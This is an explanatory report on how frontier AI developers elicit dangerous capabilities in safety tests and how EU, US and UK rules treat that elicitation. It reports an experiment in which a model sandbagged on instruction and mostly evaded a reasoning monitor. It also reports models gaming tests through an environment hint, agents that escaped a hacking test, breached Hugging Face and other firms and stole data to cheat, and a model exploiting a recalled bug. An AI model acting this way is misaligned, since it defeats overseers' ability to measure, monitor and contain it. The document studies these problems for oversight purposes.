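In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model some distance before it reached a dangerous level of capability. It aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Repeating the tests lets testers use newer elicitation methods, but this helps only if they update the setup each time.

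### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of current developer practice because Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology and chemistry, and below "High" in AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to do AI research.

The number of attempts per task has not grown steadily over the years. OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts in 2024 and o3 twelve in 2025. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30, and a government test of o1 allowed ten, each with up to 100 turns. In the two hacking tests of Astra for which OpenAI gives a number, it was four or five. What has changed much more is how much a model can do within one attempt. GPT-4o had a command line and 30 rounds of tool use. The setups for Astra included these:

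| Test | What Astra had | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attack a JavaScript engine through known bugs | Source code, the fix for each bug, debugging tools | Results pooled over five attempts |
| SRE-Bench: work out what compiled programs do | The programs, without source code | One attempt and four attempts |
| ExploitGym: turn known bugs into working attacks | Source code and a description of each bug, but no internet | A token cap, with no time limit |
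| Find and exploit new flaws in a real browser and operating system | OpenAI's Codex agent, web access, up to 64 subagents | Success after 12 to 41 hours |

The card's text doesn't give the size of the token cap on ExploitGym, so readers can't tell from it whether the cap is generous.

In the tests on real software, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Because the experts could not give hints, the test shows what Astra can do on its own. It probably understates what a skilled attacker could achieve with Astra because, as OpenAI points out, human researchers normally direct such agents and keep them out of dead ends.

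Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench pools five attempts at each bug. OpenAI counts every distinct achievement that any of the five reaches, out of 16 per bug, and an attempt that runs code of the attacker's choice earns full marks. If no single attempt reached more than 6 achievements but the five together reached 8 different ones, the score for that bug would be 50%, although the best attempt earned only 38%. A pooled score is therefore a weaker measure of how often one attempt would succeed. In Irregular's tests on ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

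OpenAI also suspects that memory inflated the ExploitBench result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given and instead used a different published bug that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from bugs disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusals as successes

Astra refused more questions than earlier models did on some of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI dealt with this by calculating a second score, in which every refusal counts as a correct answer:

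| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (faulty published protocols) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On one test, the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment moves Astra's score from below an 80% threshold to above it. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, or 63%, and the adjustment adds 16, which raises the score to 90%. If those 16 were the only questions it refused, excluding them would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, did exclude refused questions, so its biology scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

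Counting refusals as correct is cautious and takes no extra work, but it corrects only for refusals. Better tools or further training might also have turned some wrong answers into right ones. The adjustment also makes progress hard to follow, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training rather than new ability.

OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra for the "Critical" level in biology. Removing refusals made little difference to the scores. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35 at predicting how mutations change a protein's function, against a threshold of 0.60. They scored 0.42 and 0.45 at predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, against a threshold of 0.75.

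### Where a low score decides the rating

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity because of things Astra did, so that rating would stand even if elicitation had been poor. The quality of elicitation matters most for Astra's ratings below "Critical" in biology and below "High" in self-improvement, which OpenAI based partly on things Astra failed to do.

Astra's score on one biology test looks suspiciously low. In the test, which OpenAI was about to retire, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to find the one that bound to a target, without knowing that there was only one. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, but Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. Picking one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time. A model that is never right is probably answering in the wrong form, for instance by naming several candidates. Under METR's guidelines, a new model doing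 worse than its predecessor at basic skills is a sign of bad elicitation.

OpenAI does not explain the zero. It retired the test mainly because some earlier versions of Astra had inferred that there was only one right answer from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the words "single_true". The biology rating relies on the replacement tests instead, but an unexplained zero from a company's most capable model still suggests that nobody had fully debugged the retired test's setup.

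The self-improvement tests also have tight limits. In one, the model has to improve a small open-source language model by training it further. The original benchmark allows ten hours for this, and OpenAI's "Lite" version allows five, with one H100 chip. In another, Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI reports this result as below its "High" threshold. A capability curve could show whether more time, or the 64 subagents from the hacking tests, would have raised these scores.

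OpenAI tried various scaffolds and prompts, but it writes that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could elicit more capability than its own or its partners' tests did.

### Could Astra hide an ability?

OpenAI also tested whether it would notice if Astra sandbagged. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI system checked their written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure.

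When the models were also told to avoid detection, this monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all the questions it had deliberately failed, but caught Astra on fewer than 11%. It never caught Astra on a software engineering test. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperformed in the real tests. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the result does mean that testers can't conclude much from Astra's reasoning when it appears to show an honest attempt. In the sandbagging exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, training the model on the kind of task being tested worked best, and OpenAI doesn't mention such training in its account of Astra's capability tests.

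### Adler and Stein-Perlman on what developers leave out

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had already criticized the lack of training on dangerous tasks. He wanted developers to build and test "task-specific" versions of their models, trained to be as good as possible at something like designing a new bioweapon. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to this, and Adler could not tell from its public reports whether it was doing so.

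A reader replied to Adler that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep improving scaffolds afterwards. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter but said companies sometimes already have a specialised version in-house and don't seem to test even that version. Another commenter, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled that everyone then expected fine-tuning to eventually become part of it.

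In August 2025, OpenAI came closest to what Adler had asked for, with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before it released the weights. Choosing an open-weight model made some sense, because attackers can't easily retrain a model they can reach only through OpenAI's products. Task-specific training also produces a model that would be very dangerous to lose. But those arguments concern misuse by outsiders, and they don't address stolen weights or a model that hides what it can do. The case for task-specific training is therefore stronger for Astra than it was for the models Adler wrote about.

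Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, has complained more about reporting. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on AI Lab Watch, notes that the 2025 framework plans for cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, rigorous "Deep Dives", but gives no details of the capability evaluations themselves. A company could therefore follow the framework with either strong or weak elicitation.

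Stein-Perlman judged in 2024 that developers' elicitation for these tests seemed quite basic, and that Google DeepMind was the best of the leading companies at explaining its methods but the worst at sharing models with outside testers before release. Stein-Perlman also suggested that a company that keeps its scaffold secret should run it on a public benchmark, so that others can compare it with published scaffolds. OpenAI's use of its standard Codex agent for the hardest tests of Astra partly achieves this, since outsiders can try Codex themselves. The card gives far less detail about the scaffolds used for the biology tests.

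### What outside evaluators can do with the access they get

Outside evaluators could make up for some of these gaps, but what they can try depends on what the developer lets them do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide access to the model into levels, which allow different kinds of elicitation:

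| Access | What evaluators can try | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Public version only | Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts, within usage limits | A view past the safeguards; results before release |
| Black-box, before release | The same, sometimes with refusals removed and the reasoning visible | Any view of the model's internals |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words | Full internals and fine-tuning |
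| White-box | Also fine-tuning and full access to internals | Only data, skill and time |

Black-box access is the most common kind. It is enough for most of the methods that sharply raised scores in 2024. Project Naptime and Palisade's agent, for example, needed only to send text to a model and run its commands. The training methods that exposed sandbagging models require more access. The levels of access overlap, though, since METR fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2024 without seeing the weights, through a service that OpenAI offered to the public.

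Outside evaluators also benefit from information about the model. METR tested o1 without knowing its tool format, and a page of documentation might have helped more than access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers also share their own test results and methods, so that outsiders can look for blind spots instead of repeating the same tests.

Time is often the tightest limit. Outside testing before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had similarly little time with o1-preview.

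The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives an idea of what fits into a week. The institute, then in its first year, described three tiers of testing:

- Light: automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard: elicitation tailored to the model and some expert testing, over one to two weeks.
- Elevated: full testing by experts and sometimes trials with human participants, over several weeks.

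The AI Security Institute had low confidence that its light tier of elicitation would show the most a model could do. An evaluator with less than a week can hardly get beyond that tier, which leaves little time to tailor elicitation to the model. Even with all its methods, including fine-tuning and breaking safeguards, the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be close to the most that a well-motivated attacker might elicit. It planned to move up a tier when a quick test produced a worrying result. This saves effort, but a quick test that under-elicits the model may miss the worrying result. The institute listed this as an open question.

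Testers had different levels of access to Astra before its release. SecureBio received both an ordinary version and one that did not refuse biology questions, with OpenAI's safety filters switched off. This let its researchers directly measure the model's performance without refusals. On a task of reproducing published biological AI models, the non-refusing version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability in a sealed environment without public internet access, while OpenAI's own experts had let Astra use the web.

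The AI Security Institute examined how well people could monitor Astra. It finished four tests that involved no agent work but could not complete the agent tests. Summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of the steps in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It published its result on the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026, about three months after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

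### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious reason not to give outside evaluators models without refusals or permission to fine-tune. An evaluator could use a model without refusals to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who fine-tune a model also learn which dangerous abilities it has and how to get past its filters, and this knowledge could leak. OpenAI tightened its own controls in 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It encrypted versions of Astra, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply. These controls slow testing, and an outside team would have to follow them too.

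These precautions can also restrict elicitation. OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run, partly to give it fewer ways to cheat or escape. In 2024, tests often lacked software or internet access by mistake. Testers may now withhold them deliberately from a model as good at hacking as Astra, but they have to accept that this may lower its score.

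Trade secrets are another reason. Researchers have shown that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists trade secrets among the grounds for removing material from public Risk Reports, along with public safety, privacy and legal duties.

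The remaining reasons are staff time and release dates. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and oversee the work. Longer tests take more of that person's time and may delay a launch. Anthropic's own testers also have deadlines, as shown by the six-month interval the company adopted in 2024.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers could handle most of these problems with methods already used in other industries. Evaluators could run a limited set of white-box tests through a controlled interface without holding the weights. They could also have temporary accounts, read sensitive documents on site, and work with one named contact. This seems right for documents and staff time, but less convincing for the deepest access to the strongest models, where the technology for protecting secrets is still slow and awkward. For example, some of the secure systems they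 discuss need every party to be online at once.

None of this explains why a tester should get five days instead of twenty. Extra time with the same black-box access reveals no more about the model's design. It mainly takes up the developer's staff time and perhaps delays the release.

### Reviewing the evidence instead of the model

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning without running any tests. Under Anthropic's terms for this kind of review, the reviewer sees the Risk Report with almost nothing removed, has 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Anthropic asks for reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company. Its policy requires a full review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed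 up AI research and omits information that matters to the judgment of risk. In other cases, Anthropic describes regular outside review as a practice it is working towards.

In October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

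An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends heavily on elicitation. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the tests were sensible, but would have to run the model to find an ability the tests missed.

During the review, METR saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

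## Has any elicitation guidance become legally binding?

Some has, mainly in the European Union. EU law requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them with state-of-the-art methods. Most of the large American developers have signed a code of practice that makes this requirement more specific by committing them to minimise under-elicitation. No reported enforcement case has centred on elicitation so far, and outside the EU the rules on dangerous capability tests largely let developers choose the setup.

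Guidance can have one of five degrees of force:

| Degree of force | Examples in December 2026 | What a developer risks by testing with a weak setup |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Guidelines from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and NIST | Criticism |
| A developer's own promise | Safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call | Criticism for breaking its word |
| A promise that the law makes it publish and keep | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | A fine, if the setup breaks the published promise |
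| A code that can show compliance with a law | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Losing its simplest way to show compliance |
| A statutory duty | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | A fine, or restrictions on selling the model |

### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

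Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to *Article 55*, a copy of the law hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The article does not mention elicitation, scaffolds or inference budgets. Under the article alone, a provider could argue that it complied by running a respected benchmark with a minimal agent. The Code of Practice provides the detail.

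### What the Code requires on elicitation

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers elicitation in model evaluations, signatories must test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix gives fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffolding and tools as examples.

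Whatever techniques they choose, signatories have to do at least two things:

- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario"
- "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model a scaffold and tools equivalent to those in planned products

The second requirement is useful because testers can misjudge which scaffold is best. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, than in the leaderboard's own scaffold. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for a dangerous capability under this rule, it would have needed something equivalent to Claude Code, even if its testers had believed another scaffold was better.

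The first requirement depends on who the provider thinks will misuse the model, because signatories write their own risk scenarios. A provider whose scenario involves a lone novice has much less elicitation to match than one whose scenario involves a well-funded group. Appendix 3.2 doesn't specify the misuser's resources in figures, but the chapter does so for attackers trying to steal a model's weights. Signatories must consider attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

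The listed techniques are only examples, so a signatory that skips fine-tuning has not automatically broken the Code. OpenAI, which has signed, reports no training on dangerous tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Its compliance would depend on whether the methods it did use were state of the art. Signatories must keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular method and, if asked, give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

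Several other provisions support Appendix 3.2. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. Before release, it must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes how it elicited the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office could use those samples to notice some basic faults, such as an agent whose commands never ran, without repeating the test.

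Evaluation teams, including outside ones, must have enough time, computing power and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods, which is far longer than some outside evaluators have had. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. This could help uncover abilities that testers missed before release.

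### Exceptions that depend on good elicitation

The lighter tests that signatories run at set points during development don't have to follow the evaluation appendix. Signatories may also use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. This second exception is reasonable when a model fails tasks far easier than the harmful one, but a provider can't rule out much with a test that under-elicits the model.

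The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models has a related weakness. It lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if a new model appears no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. But a poor setup can make the more capable model score lower, as when the leaderboard's scaffold ranked Opus 4.5 below the older Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench.

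CORE-Bench does not measure a systemic risk, and the Code's other conditions should catch many such mistakes. The signatory must allow for measurement errors and must know of no other reason to expect more risk. Even so, the exemption from outside testing depends partly on the kind of score that outside testing is supposed to check.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Before the first 26 signatories joined, Meta had announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

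Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies to every provider of such a model on the EU market. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta could in principle use a different or better elicitation method, but it would have to explain why that method reflects the state of the art without relying on the Code.

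According to the chapter's objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory has complied with the law. A company would have more certainty if it followed a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. The law would then presume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers.

Outsiders can use Appendix 3.2 to assess any developer's elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the appendix with the elicitation reported by eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. The comparison records details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on weapons of mass destruction. Because it relies on what companies publish, a thorough test reported in little detail could look worse than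 it was.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

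The AI Office's power to run its own tests is the most relevant to elicitation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model if a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run these evaluations.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can demand to evaluate a model, which may include the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter when an agent needs to run for many hours. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off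 the market before opening formal proceedings.

With this access, the Office could fine-tune a model, remove its refusals and run it in the developer's best scaffold. Outside evaluators usually get much less access. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI Safety unit. They expected the systemic-risk duties to cover about 5 to 15 providers. This small number makes the Office's work more manageable, but several of those providers release new models every few months.

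### What counts as the state of the art?

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A signatory therefore can't defend weak elicitation just by showing that its competitors test the same way. But the definition is too general to settle whether 50 million tokens are enough, or whether a cyber test without fine-tuning still qualifies.

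No published guideline discussed so far settles this question. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code and partly on California's law, but METR says it does not believe the example is state of the art.

Charnock and colleagues found the same gap in the Code's rules on access for outside evaluators. They proposed matching "best practice" to black-box access, the "state of the art" to grey-box access, and "more innovative" methods to white-box access. This fits awkwardly with Appendix 3.2, which lists fine-tuning as an example of state-of-the-art elicitation, because fine-tuning requires white-box access in their scheme. An outside team with grey-box access would have to leave any fine-tuning to the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect these standards to change over time.

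The European Commission has been more specific about another part of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the section on who at a company is responsible for managing risk and turns it into a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for elicitation could include the budget at which scores levelled off, the scaffolds tried and the share of failures caused by refusals.

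Until there is one, providers decide much of this themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing the law using definitions that it hardly controls and can't easily compare, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when a company may stop testing. *A call for better risk modelling* (Jan and Charbel) argues that the same vagueness is an opportunity, because if researchers outside the companies improve the state of the art, signatories will have to keep up. On that reading, a voluntary guideline or an academic paper could acquire some legal force by showing that a better method exists.

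### Enforcement has so far concerned escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The inquiries that have drawn the most attention are about containment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped from their test environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the models broke into systems at Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

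*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute that the Act applies. They point to a research exemption in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

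This dispute could affect elicitation too. If the lawyers are right, the duty to evaluate may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even one that helps to build its successors. The Code is broader, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

Strong elicitation also makes containment harder. Testers remove refusals, add hacking tools and let the model run for hours, which makes an escape more likely or more damaging. If regulators punish escapes but never examine how well companies elicit capabilities, a company could reduce its legal risk by testing less thoroughly. An investigation would therefore do better to examine both the escape and the quality of the elicitation.

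### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

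SB 53 sets no minimum standard for elicitation, so its effect depends on what the developer has promised. A company that promised to fine-tune a model before every dangerous capability test, and then did not, could face a penalty. If a law like SB 53 had applied at the time, Anthropic might have violated it by not using some basic techniques that its 2023 policy required. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of only "significant effort", so making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

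New York came closer to a rule on elicitation. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer to describe how it would test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. These methods correspond roughly to fine-tuning, increasing the inference budget and adding a scaffold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such list. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

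### US federal policy and the UK

Federal policy on elicitation consists of voluntary guidance. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), leading companies promised to report on the safety of significant new models, including the tests they had run for dangerous capabilities. That October, an executive order by President Biden went further and told developers of the largest models to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. This could have given federal guidance on elicitation some legal weight, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

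In August 2026, CSIS was still recommending that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop test protocols for different kinds of attackers. CSIS also wanted Congress to fund access for independent evaluators.

The UK has some of the most advanced public testing, but no law requires it. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, who can still decide how early the institute gets access to a model and for how long. Its elicitation protocol is only advice. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter praised the institute's recruitment of technical experts but noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement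 on AI regulation" (December 2026).

### International declarations and Amodei's proposals

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and consider results from outside evaluators as appropriate. The commitments are voluntary and set no standard for elicitation. Their main effect on it has been to lead companies to publish safety frameworks, many of which include promises about elicitation.

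Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The call includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

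In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The rules would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. A government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would give testers far more time than they usually have now. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much elicitation an adequate assessment requires. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

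### Fixed minimum requirements

A regulator could avoid the vagueness of "state of the art" by prescribing a test setup. For example, it could require every cyber test to use at least 50 million tokens per attempt, context compaction, ten attempts and a version of the model without refusals.

A fixed rule would make results easier to compare. A larger token budget alone raised the AI Security Institute's time horizon estimates for the strongest models about sevenfold. If two companies test at different budgets, a reader may mistake the effect of the budget for a difference between their models. A fixed rule would also make it harder for a company to under-test unnoticed, because anyone who saw the test records could check whether it had followed the rule. This would help an office with only 36 evaluators, who can verify a token limit much faster than they can judge a whole elicitation strategy.

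The main drawback of such rules is that they go out of date within months. A limit of 2.5 million tokens seemed generous for the models of early 2025 but was far too low for the strongest models a year later. Prescribing a scaffold would be even riskier, because a scaffold that suits today's models may hold back the next ones, as METR found with o1.

Developers can also game a fixed elicitation procedure. If they know the exact scaffold and prompts, they could train a model to do badly with them. More often, a company would probably do only what is required, so a requirement meant as a minimum would become the usual level of effort.

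A rule could require testers to raise the token budget until the score levels off, or to report that the score was still rising when they stopped. As models improve, this rule would stay useful longer than one that sets a fixed number of tokens, though it could become very expensive for models that keep making progress past a billion tokens.

### Does a duty to use the state of the art solve both problems?

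It deals well with outdated methods, because a signatory that used a 2024 scaffold in December 2026 could not defend that choice by saying that the Code had not changed. It also makes gaming harder, because there is no single prescribed method to prepare for and the duty also covers deception by the model.

It does much less to make companies' scores comparable, because two companies could both use state-of-the-art elicitation but with different scaffolds, budgets and numbers of attempts.

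Whether the guidance prevents developers from quietly under-testing their models depends on who sees the details. The AI Office receives a description of the elicitation and can ask for more samples. The public may get only a summary of the Model Report, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Developers also know more than the Office about which methods work best on their own models, and may keep those methods secret.

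A company could also meet the duty in good faith and still miss a major capability. Before December 2025, for example, an outside tester could reasonably have believed that the CORE-Bench leaderboard's scaffold was among the best available. The Code's requirements to match real use and leave a safety margin are valuable because they don't depend on the tester knowing the best method.

A combination would probably work better than either kind of rule alone. Developers could use the strongest elicitation they can for the safety decision, and also run one simple, fixed setup so that outsiders can compare models. The AI Security Institute already keeps a simple scaffold and token limit for this purpose. The comparison run would take little work compared with the full test, and developers would have less to gain from gaming it, since no safety decision would depend on it.

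The developer could also publish the choices behind the stronger test. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring companies to make particular ones. For elicitation, it could cover the assumed attacker, the budget, the fine-tuning and the reason for stopping. The Code already requires signatories to give the AI Office much of this information, so the extra work would mostly be deciding what is safe to publish.
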